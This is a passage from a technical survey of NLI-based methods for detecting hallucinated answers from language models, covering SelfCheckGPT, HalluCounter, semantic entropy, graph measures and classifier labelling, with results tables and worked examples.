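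A more general solution is to combine the question and answer into one statement. Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018), in *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, turned "Who called Taylor?" and "Liz" into "Liz called Taylor". They first wrote grammatical rules to do this, then paid people to write or correct about 100,000 statements and trained a neural network on them. The network's output matched a human version word for word about half the time, which understates its success because several wordings are often acceptable.

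Some of the network's mistakes changed the meaning. Given the question of when Johnson crashed into the wall and the answer "halfway through the race", it wrote that Johnson "shot into the wall". A detector that tested this statement would be checking a claim the language model never made.

The rewritten statement can be true or false, so it can serve as a hypothesis, but it still needs a premise that contains evidence. Demszky and colleagues used the passage that accompanied each question in a reading-comprehension dataset as the premise. They warn that a wrong answer does not always contradict the passage, because the passage may not settle the matter. An unanswerable question does not always produce a neutral pair either. If the passage describes a score only as negative, the exact score is unknown, but the answer "10" still contradicts the passage.

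### Checking the statement against a passage

Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, built a full answer checker on this idea. It has four steps:

1. A question-answering model picks an answer from a passage.
2. A language model rewrites the question and answer as a statement, which becomes the hypothesis.
3. Another model takes the sentence that contains the answer and rewrites it to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "The series" with "The series The Good Place". This becomes the premise.
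4. An NLI model scores the pair, and the checker uses the entailment score as its confidence in the answer.

One of their questions asks who plays the bad guy in *The Good Place*. The answer, Ted Danson, is correct. But the premise mentions only that Danson plays Michael, who introduces the main character to a heaven-like place, not that Michael is the villain, so the NLI model rejects the answer. This is the right result for checking evidence, but it would be a false alarm in a hallucination detector.

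Chen and colleagues examined 100 errors on each of three datasets. In 42 of the TriviaQA errors and 23 of those on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the NLI model had rejected a correct answer because the passage did not support it. The rewriting steps caused fewer than ten errors per dataset. In one, the question-answering model answered "How old is the vice president of the United States?" with "Mike Pence", and the rewriting produced "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States". That statement was true at the time, so it hid the fact that the answer did not give an age.

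The checker was good at spotting questions that the passage could not answer. On SQuAD 2.0, an NLI model trained only on MNLI rejected 78.5% of the answers to unanswerable questions and accepted 82.5% of the correct answers to answerable ones. However, it was a worse general measure of confidence than the question-answering model's own confidence. The best results came from combining the two after adding question-answering examples to the NLI training data. When the system answered only the fifth of questions it was most confident about, its average F1 (word overlap with the correct answer) rose from 81.6 to 87.1.

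Chen and colleagues also tried joining the answer to the unconverted question, which lowered performance on all the datasets. The premise was a passage in each case. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes the same conversion, so the approach has remained in use.

### Adding the contradiction score

Chen and colleagues treated neutral and contradiction alike, as a lack of entailment. Fortier-Dubois and Rosati (2022), in *Using contradictions improves question answering systems*, asked whether contradiction is useful as a separate signal. They reasoned that an answer the passage doesn't mention might be correct, but one it contradicts should be rejected.

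They used 16 datasets, nine with multiple-choice questions and seven with answers taken word for word from the passage. As before, a language model rewrote each question and answer as a statement. The model sometimes left out the answer when the question was long or complicated, so the researchers added the answer to the end of any statement that contained less than half of its words. The premise was the whole passage. Their main NLI model was a larger version of DeBERTa trained on MNLI.

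A logistic regression then combined up to three numbers: the question-answering model's confidence (*Q*), the entailment score (*E*) and the contradiction score (*C*). It estimates the probability that an answer is correct as

1 / (1 + exp(−(*b* + *w*₁*Q* + *w*₂*E* + *w*₃*C*))),

where *b* and the weights come from 100 training examples from a single dataset. In one fitted version, the weights were 2.85 for confidence, 0.92 for entailment and −0.75 for contradiction. For a multiple-choice question, the system chose the option with the highest estimated probability.

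The table gives the averages that Fortier-Dubois and Rosati report. The multiple-choice columns show accuracy, and the text-answer columns show F1. The first column covers all the multiple-choice questions. In the other columns, the system answers only the 20% or 50% of questions it is most confident about.

| Scores used | Multiple choice, all | Multiple choice, 20% | Multiple choice, 50% | Text answers, 20% | Text answers, 50% |
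|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 84.08 | 97.45 | 94.52 | 72.77 | 67.76 |
| Confidence and entailment | 84.31 | 95.40 | 93.43 | 74.99 | 68.68 |
| Confidence and contradiction | 84.33 | 97.57 | 94.74 | 74.19 | 68.46 |
| All three | 84.57 | 95.43 | 93.90 | 74.96 | 68.93 |
| Entailment | 74.50 | 93.50 | 91.24 | 67.62 | 65.32 |
| Contradiction | 76.58 | 94.79 | 92.13 | 68.27 | 66.37 |

Adding both NLI scores raised multiple-choice accuracy from 84.08 to 84.57, or about one more correct answer in every 200 questions. With two other NLI models, the combined averages were 84.16 and 84.09, so the gain depended on a strong NLI model.

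Contradiction alone scored higher than entailment alone in every column, but in the multiple-choice average this was because of one dataset, CosmosQA. Its questions ask for common-sense conclusions that the passage rarely states, and contradiction alone scored 59.26 on it, compared with 36.18 for entailment alone. Across the other eight datasets, entailment was ahead by about half a point. This fits the researchers' reasoning that contradiction should help most when the passage doesn't state the correct answer.

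When the system could skip multiple-choice questions, adding entailment made it less accurate than using confidence alone. Adding only contradiction improved accuracy slightly, again because of CosmosQA. In a version described in the appendix, the system first ranks the options and then decides which questions to answer. Confidence and contradiction together scored 94.79 at 20% in that version, below the 97.45 for confidence alone. The multiple-choice results are therefore weak evidence that contradiction helps a system decide when to answer.

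The gains were larger for text answers, about two points for the most confident 20%. Much of this came from SQuAD 2.0, where F1 rose from 30.52 to 37.64 with all three scores. Many SQuAD 2.0 questions have no answer in the passage, and Chen and colleagues had already found that NLI was good at rejecting answers to such questions.

### The neutral score

Fortier-Dubois and Rosati left the neutral score out of their results because it had almost no effect. Across the multiple-choice datasets, its average correlation with correctness was −0.06, compared with 0.37 for entailment and −0.47 for contradiction. But the correlation varied widely between datasets. It was −0.50 on QASC, a set of science questions, and +0.21 on CosmosQA. A high neutral score can suggest that an answer is wrong if the passage should support it, but right if the passage was unlikely to support it anyway.

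Another reason the neutral score could not have helped much is mathematical. If the three scores are probabilities, they add up to 1, so the neutral score is always 1 − *E* − *C*. A logistic regression that already has *E* and *C* gets no new information from it, however strongly it correlates with correctness. HalluCounter uses raw logits, which have no fixed sum, so its neutral score can contain information that the other two do not, and the earlier result is no reason to drop it.

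### From a passage to a bare question

Urlana and colleagues cite Fortier-Dubois and Rosati as their reason for using question–answer scores, but that earlier study always used a passage as the premise, never the question. A question about Australia's capital cannot contradict the statement that Sydney is the capital, as a passage about Australia can. The study therefore provides no direct evidence that comparing an answer with the question alone helps detect errors.

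The study's hypothesis was a full statement, whereas HalluCounter uses the language model's response as it stands. The study could also use the question-answering model's confidence, which is unavailable to a black-box detector. In the multiple-choice tests, confidence correlated with correctness much more strongly than any NLI score did, but for text answers its correlation was only 0.19, compared with 0.31 for entailment. The multiple-choice system also compared several answers to the same question, so wording that raised every contradiction score would not have affected the choice. HalluCounter applies one classifier to answers to many different questions. Fortier-Dubois and Rosati suspect that comparing answers to the same question matters, because most of the correlations were weaker for text answers, where the system had only one answer per question.

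Two of their findings are more likely to carry over. Contradiction and a lack of entailment are different signals, so a classifier should receive both scores. The contradiction score was also more informative than the label, and HalluCounter keeps the full scores. In the multiple-choice tests, the score's correlation with correctness was −0.47, but only −0.28 when the researchers recorded just whether it was above 50%.

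Only HalluCounter's comparisons can show whether the scores help when the premise is a bare question. Even if they do, the reason may have little to do with the answers. The scores vary with the wording of the question, so a classifier could use them to recognise the kinds of question that language models often get wrong. Urlana and colleagues found some of the highest hallucination rates on maths problems and some of the lowest on general knowledge, and these questions look very different. Such a classifier could do well on a mixed test set and still be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question, such as "Canberra" from "Sydney".

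## Scoring sampled answers against each other

If a language model answers "Canberra" in one sample and "Sydney" in another, at least one of the answers is wrong. An NLI model can detect the conflict without any information about Australia. Answer–answer scores are therefore more clearly linked to factual errors than question–answer scores are, as long as the wrong answers vary.

### Checking a passage sentence by sentence

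Manakul and colleagues designed SelfCheckGPT for passages of several sentences. The language model first writes the passage under test at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness. It then writes *N* = 20 more passages from the same prompt at temperature 1. In the NLI version of the method, each of the 20 passages serves in turn as the premise, with one sentence of the original passage as the hypothesis. The sentence's score is the average of the 20 contradiction scores, calculated without the neutral class:

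*S* = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₂₀) / 20.

Suppose a sentence gives someone's birth year as 1950. Fifteen of the other passages give different years and produce contradiction scores of 0.95, while five agree and produce scores of 0.05. The sentence's score is the average of these, 0.725, which makes it suspect. A passage's score is the average of its sentences' scores.

Manakul and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3. They asked it for Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, mostly people, from the longest fifth of the articles in a dataset of Wikipedia biographies. Annotators labelled the 1,908 sentences in these passages, marking 761 as entirely false, 631 as partly false and 516 as accurate. Two people labelled 201 of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.75 for the choice between accurate and not accurate. When they disagreed, the researchers kept the harsher label.

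The table shows average precision for finding false and accurate sentences, and the correlation between the method's passage scores and human scores. All figures are multiplied by 100.

| Method | False sentences | Accurate sentences | Correlation for passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 72.96 | 27.04 | – |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.21 | 53.97 | 57.04 |
| Rarest word | 85.63 | 58.47 | 64.71 |
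| NLI contradiction | 92.50 | 66.08 | 74.14 |
| Prompt | 93.42 | 67.09 | 78.32 |

The prompt version uses ChatGPT to check whether each sampled passage supports the sentence, scoring "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1. It did best, but it requires running a large language model on every sentence-sample pair, or about 160 times per passage. Manakul and colleagues therefore suggest that the NLI version may be the most practical.

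The rarest-word method, which uses no NLI, counts how often each word of a sentence appears across the passages and scores the sentence by its least common word. On false sentences, it improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as the NLI method did. Much of the signal in these biographies therefore came from names and dates that appeared in one passage and in few or none of the others.

In a harder test, the methods had to find entirely false sentences in the 206 passages that GPT-3 had not made up from start to finish. Guessing scored 29.72, the NLI version 45.17 and the prompt version 53.19, a much wider gap between the two versions than before.

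Manakul and colleagues also replaced the 20 samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. The NLI version's correlation with the human scores rose from 74.14 to 78.84, but its average precision on false sentences fell from 92.50 to 91.18. The samples were almost as useful as a short reference text, which suggests that GPT-3's false details usually changed from one sample to the next. Newer models' errors may vary less.

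### Three averages for each answer

HalluCounter applies the same idea to short answers. Urlana and colleagues limited each answer to 32 tokens, so most are a phrase or a single sentence, and the method compares whole answers. It scores each of the *k* answers against the other *k* − 1, whereas SelfCheckGPT scores only the original passage.

If *e*ᵢⱼ, *n*ᵢⱼ and *c*ᵢⱼ are the entailment, neutral and contradiction scores between answers *i* and *j*, the three features of answer *i* are

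- *E*ᵢ = the sum of *e*ᵢⱼ over all *j* ≠ *i*, divided by *k* − 1;
- *N*ᵢ = the sum of *n*ᵢⱼ over all *j* ≠ *i*, divided by *k* − 1;
- *C*ᵢ = the sum of *c*ᵢⱼ over all *j* ≠ *i*, divided by *k* − 1.

SelfCheckGPT's NLI version uses only the average contradiction score, which serves directly as its hallucination score. HalluCounter passes the average entailment, neutrality and contradiction scores to a classifier, which can learn, for example, that low average entailment suggests a hallucination even when average contradiction is also low.

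### When most of the answers are wrong

The averages can mislead. For example, Urlana and colleagues list eight sampled answers to a quiz clue about a machine for sending letters or photos by telephone. Six name a modem, and only two give the correct answer, a fax machine.

Suppose an ideal NLI model gives an entailment probability of 1 to any two answers that name the same machine, and a contradiction probability of 1 to any two that name different machines. Each modem answer then agrees with five of the other seven answers and conflicts with two. These are idealised scores, not the ones HalluCounter calculated:

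| Answer | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the six modem answers | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 | 0 | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 |
| Each of the two fax answers | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 | 0 | 6/7 ≈ 0.86 |

The correct answers look much more suspicious than the wrong ones. A classifier that had learned to associate contradiction with hallucination would probably accept the six wrong "modem" answers and flag the two correct "fax" answers, and the majority vote would then accept the whole set. HalluCounter classified this question as not hallucinated and recommended "Modem." as the best answer.

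A more accurate NLI model would only measure agreement between the answers more exactly. If *m* of the *k* answers share a meaning and contradict all the others, an ideal model gives each of those *m* answers an entailment average of (*m* − 1)/(*k* − 1) and a contradiction average of (*k* − *m*)/(*k* − 1). Both averages depend only on how many answers agree, so they are useful only if the answers a language model gives most often tend to be right.

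Real scores will be less clear-cut. As Urlana and colleagues describe the method, the NLI model receives the two answers without the question. An office can have both a modem and a fax machine, so the model could reasonably label "Modem." and "Fax machine." as neutral. The fax answers would then have an average neutral score of 6/7 and an average contradiction score of 0. A classifier could still learn from this, but it would have to treat neutral scores between short answers as a sign of disagreement.

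### Grouping answers by meaning

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) puts the question in front of both answers before running the NLI model. The answer "Paris." is not a statement, so it does not entail "The capital of France is Paris" unless it follows a question such as "What is the capital of France?"

Their method, semantic entropy, sorts the answers into groups that share a meaning. Two answers count as equivalent only if each entails the other. The algorithm works as follows:

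1. The first answer starts a group.
2. The NLI model compares the next answer with the first member of each existing group, in both directions.
3. If it chooses entailment both times, the answer joins that group. An answer that matches no group starts a new one.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until every answer has a group.

The two-way test is strict. It would normally separate an answer that gives Marie Curie's place and year of birth from one that gives only the place, even though both are true.

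Entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. If *p*(*g*) is the probability of group *g*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*g*) ln *p*(*g*).

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy of the wordings is still 0.94, but the first two answers mean the same thing, so they form a group with probability 0.9 and the semantic entropy is 0.33.

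The original version adds up the probabilities the language model assigned to the answers in each group, so it needs access to token probabilities. A later black-box version instead uses each group's share of the sampled answers. For the eight answers to the fax clue, the shares are 6/8 and 2/8 and the entropy is 0.56. With eight answers, the entropy can range from 0 if they are all identical to 2.08 if they are all different.

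Entropy can also separate cases that look the same in one answer's averages. Suppose four out of ten answers agree, and the other six either all give one rival answer or give six different answers. With ideal NLI scores, each of the four has an entailment average of 3/9 and a contradiction average of 6/9 in both cases, but the entropy is 0.67 in the first case and 1.75 in the second. HalluCounter's majority vote may recover some of this information, because the averages of the other six answers differ between the two cases.

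Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on answers from open OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used trivia questions from TriviaQA and questions about supplied passages from CoQA. The table shows the results for the 30-billion-parameter model, with ten answers per question.

| | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of groups when the answer was right | 1.89 | 1.27 |
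| Average number of groups when the answer was wrong | 3.89 | 1.77 |
| AUC of the number of groups | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| AUC of semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| AUC of length-normalised entropy, without NLI | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Wrong answers came with more disagreement, especially on TriviaQA. But the method in the last row, which uses only length-adjusted answer probabilities, scores two or three points below semantic entropy on TriviaQA and is even closer on CoQA. Most of semantic entropy's success here therefore did not depend on the NLI model. A black-box detector cannot use those probabilities, so it depends more on the NLI comparisons.

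### How accurate the groups are

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses a language model to group answers by meaning, distinguishes two grouping errors. Splitting answers that mean the same thing exaggerates the disagreement, while merging answers with different meanings hides it. NLI models can make both errors too.

Kuhn and colleagues checked their NLI model's judgements against hand labels for 300 generated answers. The model was right for 92.7% on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, although the paper's appendix gives 95.3% for CoQA and a sample size of 300 for each dataset. These figures are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't give the share of answers that matched in meaning. On CoQA, ten answers usually formed only one or two groups, so labelling every pair equivalent might also have scored well.

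A small error rate can matter because the algorithm makes many comparisons. Suppose ten answers all mean the same thing and each comparison has a 7.3% chance of wrongly separating two of them. If the errors were independent, the chance that all nine comparisons were correct would be 0.927⁹, or about 51%, so nearly half of such questions would show a false disagreement. One wrongly separated answer out of ten raises the entropy from 0 to 0.33. In practice the errors probably cluster on awkwardly worded answers, which would leave more questions unaffected.

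*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports a newer check of how accurately an NLI model groups sampled answers, using ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 100 real search queries. Claude 4.5 assessed the groups, people reviewed its judgements, and the grouping was found to be 94% accurate. Most of the errors were refusals that the NLI model had put in separate groups because they expressed the same lack of knowledge in different words.

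McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared groups of answers formed by NLI with groups formed by a person. They had GPT-4-turbo write questions with more than one correct answer, such as a request for a piece of music by Beethoven, and kept 131 after a human check. GPT-4o-mini then gave 100 answers to each question, and one person sorted the answers by meaning. Across all pairs of answers, the researchers measured how often a method agreed with the person on whether the two belonged together.

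| Method | Questions with several groups | Questions with one group |
|---|---|---|
| NLI model | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.80 |

When the person had put all the answers in one group, the NLI model wrongly separated 11% of the pairs and GPT-4o-mini wrongly separated 20%. On questions with several groups, GPT-4o-mini had higher normalised mutual information (0.72 against 0.64), so neither method was clearly better. McCabe and colleagues kept the NLI model because it was cheaper. Methods that grouped the answers by embedding distance did no better overall.

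Unlike Kuhn and colleagues, they ran the NLI model without the question. Their experiment had no version with the question, so it can't show how much the question helps. It does suggest that leaving the question out, as HalluCounter appears to do, need not ruin the comparison between answers.

Sampling temperature also affects the grouping. Kuhn and colleagues found that at a temperature of 1.5, many answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage, and their NLI model's accuracy fell to 61% on 100 hand-labelled examples. Semantic entropy worked best at 0.5, where the answers varied but still made sense. HalluCounter and SelfCheckGPT both sample at a temperature of 1.

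The groups can also depend on the order of the answers. If A means the same as B and B the same as C, then A must mean the same as C. An NLI model's judgements do not always follow this rule, so C might join a group that starts with B but not one that starts with A. Kuhn and colleagues saw no noticeable problem from this in their data. HalluCounter's averages do not depend on the order, and one misjudged pair changes an average slightly instead of creating a new group.

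### Treating the answers as a graph

Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, also avoid strict groups. In one of their examples, the question is which city had Zeus as its patron god, and the answers "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same nor completely different. A graph can record this partial similarity, whereas strict grouping has to count the answers as either the same or different.

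Each answer is a point in the graph, and the similarity between two answers is the weight of the line that joins them. Lin and colleagues tried two similarities, the NLI probability of entailment and 1 minus the NLI probability of contradiction. They put the question in front of each answer, as Kuhn and colleagues did, and averaged the scores from the two directions to get a single similarity *w*ᵢⱼ.

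The simplest measure is an answer's degree, *d*ᵢ, the sum of its similarities to all *k* answers, including itself. Dividing by *k* gives a score from 0 to 1. With ideal similarities for the fax clue, each modem answer has a degree of 6 and a score of 6/8, and each fax answer has a degree of 2 and a score of 2/8.

HalluCounter's average entailment, *E*ᵢ, is almost the same measure as the degree score. If its scores were probabilities averaged over both directions, the degree score would be (1 + (*k* − 1)*E*ᵢ)/*k*. For a modem answer, this is (1 + 7 × 5/7)/8, which is again 6/8. The measures still differ because Lin and colleagues include the question and use probabilities, while HalluCounter uses logits.

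Another measure estimates the number of different meanings without sorting the answers. It arranges the similarities in a table, or matrix, *W*, and puts the degrees on the diagonal of another matrix, *D*. From these it calculates the normalised graph Laplacian,

*L* = *I* − *D*^(−1/2) *W* *D*^(−1/2),

where *I* is the identity matrix. The eigenvalues of *L* are *k* numbers, written λ₁ to λ*ₖ*, that summarise how the points are connected. The measure is

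*U* = Σ max(0, 1 − λᵢ).

If the answers have a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between groups, *L* has one eigenvalue of 0 for each group, and its other eigenvalues are 1. Each eigenvalue of 0 adds 1 to the sum and the others add nothing, so *U* equals the number of groups, which is 2 for the fax clue.

The advantage appears when similarities are between 0 and 1. For two answers with similarity *w*, the formula simplifies to 2/(1 + *w*), so identical answers count as one meaning and unrelated answers as two. If "Olympia" and "Greece" had a similarity of 0.5, they would count as about 1.33 meanings.

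McCabe and colleagues ranked 11 measures by how well they detected incorrect answers from five language models. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the eigenvalue measure was in the top three, while semantic entropy and a simple count of the groups were between seventh and eleventh. Ten answers often miss some of the meanings the model could produce, which is a weakness of the last two measures. Using 100 answers as the standard, McCabe and colleagues found that the entropy calculated from ten was usually too low.

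McCabe and colleagues borrowed a partial remedy from ecology, where researchers estimate the number of species they have not seen from the number they have seen only once. Suppose ten answers form groups of 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1. Three of the five groups contain a single answer, so the estimate is 5 × 10/(10 − 3), or about 7.1 meanings. If every answer is different, the formula divides by zero, so McCabe and colleagues use the eigenvalue measure instead. Otherwise they take the larger of the two estimates. This combined measure ranked in the top four. If the NLI model wrongly separates answers that mean the same thing, it can create extra single-answer groups and inflate the estimate.

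### Uncertainty about a question and confidence in an answer

Semantic entropy and the eigenvalue measure each give one number for the whole set of answers to a question, which Lin and colleagues call "uncertainty". They use "confidence" for a score for a single answer, such as its degree. For the fax clue, uncertainty is the same whether a user received "modem" or "fax machine", but confidence is higher for "modem".

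A confidence score can therefore be higher for a wrong answer than for a right one, as it is here. It is still useful on average if common answers are right more often than rare ones. Lin and colleagues tested this with 20 answers per question, using a measure they call AUARC, which is the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the most suspect ones are discarded step by step. Discarding answers at random gives the model's ordinary accuracy.

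For LLaMA's answers to TriviaQA, random discarding scored 61.2 and a perfect ranking would have scored 91.2. With similarities based on contradiction, the eigenvalue measure scored 85.0 and the degree of each answer scored 88.5. Scoring each answer separately thus closed more than half of the gap between the eigenvalue measure and a perfect ranking.

HalluCounter works at the level of both the answer and the question. It computes answer–answer features for each answer, but Urlana and colleagues say they aim to find out whether the language model tends to hallucinate on a question, not to judge a single response. If six of eight answers are wrong and two are right, a single verdict on the question cannot be correct for all eight. A user could therefore receive the correct answer "Fax machine" along with a justified warning about the question.

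### Entailment or contradiction

Lin and colleagues found that the choice of similarity measure mattered more than the choice of graph measure. The next table shows their AUARC results when the average degree of all the answers is used to measure uncertainty about the question. Word overlap is the number of different words two answers share, divided by the total number of different words in the two answers, so it needs no NLI model.

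| Questions and model | Random | Entailment | 1 − contradiction | Word overlap | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, LLaMA | 61.18 | 85.27 | 85.04 | 84.29 | 87.03 |
| TriviaQA, GPT-3.5 | 87.42 | 95.00 | 94.92 | 94.62 | 99.09 |
| CoQA, LLaMA | 62.46 | 81.50 | 80.86 | 80.39 | 86.29 |
| CoQA, GPT-3.5 | 79.76 | 88.63 | 88.70 | 88.08 | 97.45 |
| Natural Questions, LLaMA | 23.63 | 41.07 | 37.27 | 40.17 | 47.67 |
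| Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 | 62.72 | 74.35 | 75.21 | 72.95 | 90.65 |

Entailment did best overall. Its largest lead over contradiction was on Natural Questions with LLaMA, where contradiction also did worse than word overlap. With GPT-3.5, the two NLI similarities were close, and contradiction was slightly ahead on two of the three datasets.

Lin and colleagues illustrate the weakness of contradiction scores with a question about why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating. The ten answers included "There's no cure", "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle". Most were poor, but they did not contradict each other, because an event can have several causes. The contradiction-based measure therefore indicated low uncertainty, while the entailment-based measure indicated high uncertainty because hardly any of the answers supported one another.

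When a question has one short answer, such as a name or a date, two different answers normally conflict, so a lack of entailment and a contradiction carry much the same information. They carry different information for "why" questions, where two answers can differ without contradicting each other. This is a reason to give a classifier both the average entailment score and the average contradiction score, though it would also need some way to distinguish the two kinds of question.

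The NLI model adds little over word overlap in this table. Word overlap was within 1.2 points of entailment in five of the six rows, and 1.4 points behind on Natural Questions with GPT-3.5. Short answers that mean the same thing often use the same words, so word overlap is enough to detect most of the agreement. NLI should matter more for longer answers, or where a single "not" reverses the meaning.

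### How many comparisons the scores require

For *k* answers, HalluCounter needs *k* question–answer comparisons and *k*(*k* − 1) answer–answer ones, counting both orders, or *k*² NLI passes in total.

| Sampled answers | Question–answer pairs | Answer–answer pairs | NLI passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 20 | 20 | 380 | 400 |

Doubling the number of answers doubles the runs of the language model but quadruples the NLI passes. Repeated answers reduce the work if the program stores its results, because the NLI model always gives the same scores for the same two texts. The eight answers to the fax clue contain only four different wordings, and only "Modem." occurs more than once. With stored results, the program would need 17 passes (four question–answer and 13 answer–answer) instead of 64.

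Semantic entropy also needs fewer passes when the answers agree, because each new answer is compared with only one member of each existing group. Ten answers take 18 passes if they all share a meaning (nine comparisons, each in two directions) and 90 if they all differ.

Lin and colleagues timed answer generation and NLI comparison on a server with eight graphics processors. The 380 comparisons between 20 different answers took about 0.8 seconds per question, while generating the answers took 2 to 11 seconds with language models of about 13 billion parameters. With a larger language model, the NLI model's share of the time will usually be even smaller. Li and colleagues likewise found that collecting the evidence often takes more resources than any other part of detection. Urlana and colleagues nevertheless list heavy computation as a limitation of HalluCounter.

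### Whether more answers help

Suppose a language model gives one answer 70% of the time and a different answer each time otherwise. Three samples will all agree 34% of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), so a detector that used three would often have no disagreement to detect. With ten samples, the chance of complete agreement is below 3%. Further samples mainly make the estimate of the 70% more precise.

In experiments, too, each additional sample helps less. SelfCheckGPT improved steadily with more samples, but the prompt version's correlation with human scores was only slightly lower with 4 samples (76.47) than with 20 (78.32). *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) tested semantic entropy on eight newer open-weight models and six tasks, grouping the answers mainly by matching their text or numbers. The average AUC was 0.733 with three samples, 0.765 with five and 0.784 with ten.

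Chejarla also let each method use the model's stated confidence to break ties. With this tie-breaking, going from five samples to ten raised the AUC of semantic entropy by only half a point. Replacing some of the samples with answers from a different family of models raised it by 1.7 to 4.0 points. A model's own samples tend to repeat its mistakes, whereas a model from another family may make different ones.

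HalluCounter gained almost nothing from extra answers. Urlana and colleagues compared three, five and ten answers on 14 test sets, and the AUC on each set varied by no more than 0.02. This suggests that nine NLI passes work about as well as 100. If the classifier had relied heavily on disagreement between the answers, three samples should have given worse results, as they did for Chejarla. It may instead have relied more on features that do not depend on the number of samples, such as the question–answer scores.

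## Training a classifier on the six scores

There is no fixed rule for deciding from the six scores whether an answer is hallucinated, because conflicting answers can get neutral scores and it is unclear what question–answer scores a correct answer should have. Urlana and colleagues therefore trained HalluCounter's classifiers on the scores of answers labelled accurate (0) or hallucinated (1).

### The questions and answers

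| Source | Training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| *Jeopardy!* clues | 24,665 | 2,741 |
| MathQA, maths word problems | 32,980 | 3,665 |
| MathQSA, maths questions | 4,956 | 550 |
| SciQ, science questions | 12,102 | 1,345 |
| GK, general knowledge | 657 | 73 |

The last four sets come from Kaggle, a site where people share datasets. Together they contain 50,695 training questions and 5,633 test questions, and about two thirds of them are from MathQA.

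Six open models each answered every question ten times: TinyLlama-1.1B, Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and two sizes of Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. With ten answers per question, one model's answers to the *Jeopardy!* training questions provide almost 250,000 examples. But if a model gives the same answer ten times, all ten examples have the same six scores, so they give the classifier little more information than one example would.

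The model was prompted to give only the answer. The 32-token limit is enough for a quiz answer but leaves almost no room to work through a maths problem. Many of the maths errors may therefore come from having no space to calculate rather than from gaps in knowledge.

Urlana and colleagues list hallucination rates of 52% to 65% for MathQA and 0% or 1% for general knowledge. These seem to be shares of the whole Kaggle test set, because for most models the four sources' figures add up to roughly the overall rate. General knowledge makes up only 1.3% of the test set, so its figure could not exceed 1.3%. MathQA makes up 65%, so TinyLlama's 65% means HalluCounter flagged nearly every MathQA question.

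### Labelling the answers

String matching searches an answer for the known correct one and labels the answer hallucinated if there is no match. This takes little compute, but the result depends on the wording. For the question about the sun's innermost layer, the listed correct answer is "The core". A literal search finds this in "The core." but not in "Core.", unless the program first removes words like "the". String matching can also miss a false answer, such as "Sydney, which replaced Canberra as the capital", because it contains the correct name.

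The alternative is to use a language model as a judge. The judge receives the question, the correct answer and the answer to be labelled, so it can compare the two answers without knowing the fact itself. Its instructions are to choose 0 if the correct answer or a variation of it appears, "even partially", and 1 if it is absent or contradicted. This is lenient, so an answer that names both Sydney and Canberra might pass.

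To compare the methods, three expert annotators labelled 500 answers. String matching agreed with their labels on 69.4% of the answers. Among the language models, Qwen2.5-32B agreed on 89.4%, Llama-3-70B on 89.6% and GPT-4o mini on 89.8%. Urlana and colleagues chose Qwen because it is open and needs less computing power.

Qwen still disagreed with people on about one answer in ten. Judges can do better on some tasks. In *HALP* (2026), a paper on questions about images, GPT-4 matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 examples.

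Neither method has a separate label for refusals. A refusal does not contain the correct answer, so the prompt instructs the judge to label it hallucinated. Yet Urlana and colleagues count it as an error when HalluCounter labels ten refusals to name the film *The Fugitive* as hallucinated, even though its training labels treat refusals the same way. *CHORD* (2026) describes a judge that first sorts answers into correct, hallucinated and abstaining, which separates refusals from false claims. Where possible, the judge's prompt also lists common wrong answers to the question.

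### How wrong labels affect training

Suppose the labelling method wrongly marks a fraction *a* of the correct answers as hallucinated and a fraction *b* of the hallucinated answers as correct, whatever their scores. If *h* is the true probability that an answer with certain scores is hallucinated, the probability that its label is "hallucinated" is

*a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*h*.

This probability rises with *h* as long as *a* + *b* is less than 1. With enough data, a classifier trained on the noisy labels will therefore rank answers in the same order as one trained on perfect labels, but the right threshold changes. If *a* is 0.30 and *b* is 0.05, an answer with a 40% risk of being hallucinated is labeled hallucinated 56% of the time. A classifier that flags everything above 50% would flag this answer, although it is probably correct.

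*Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on gamma-ray astronomy, also describes the threshold as the only difficulty under this kind of noise. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) traces the matching result for AUC to work from 2015. Both results concern what a classifier can learn in principle. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) points out that noise can still do harm when examples are limited.

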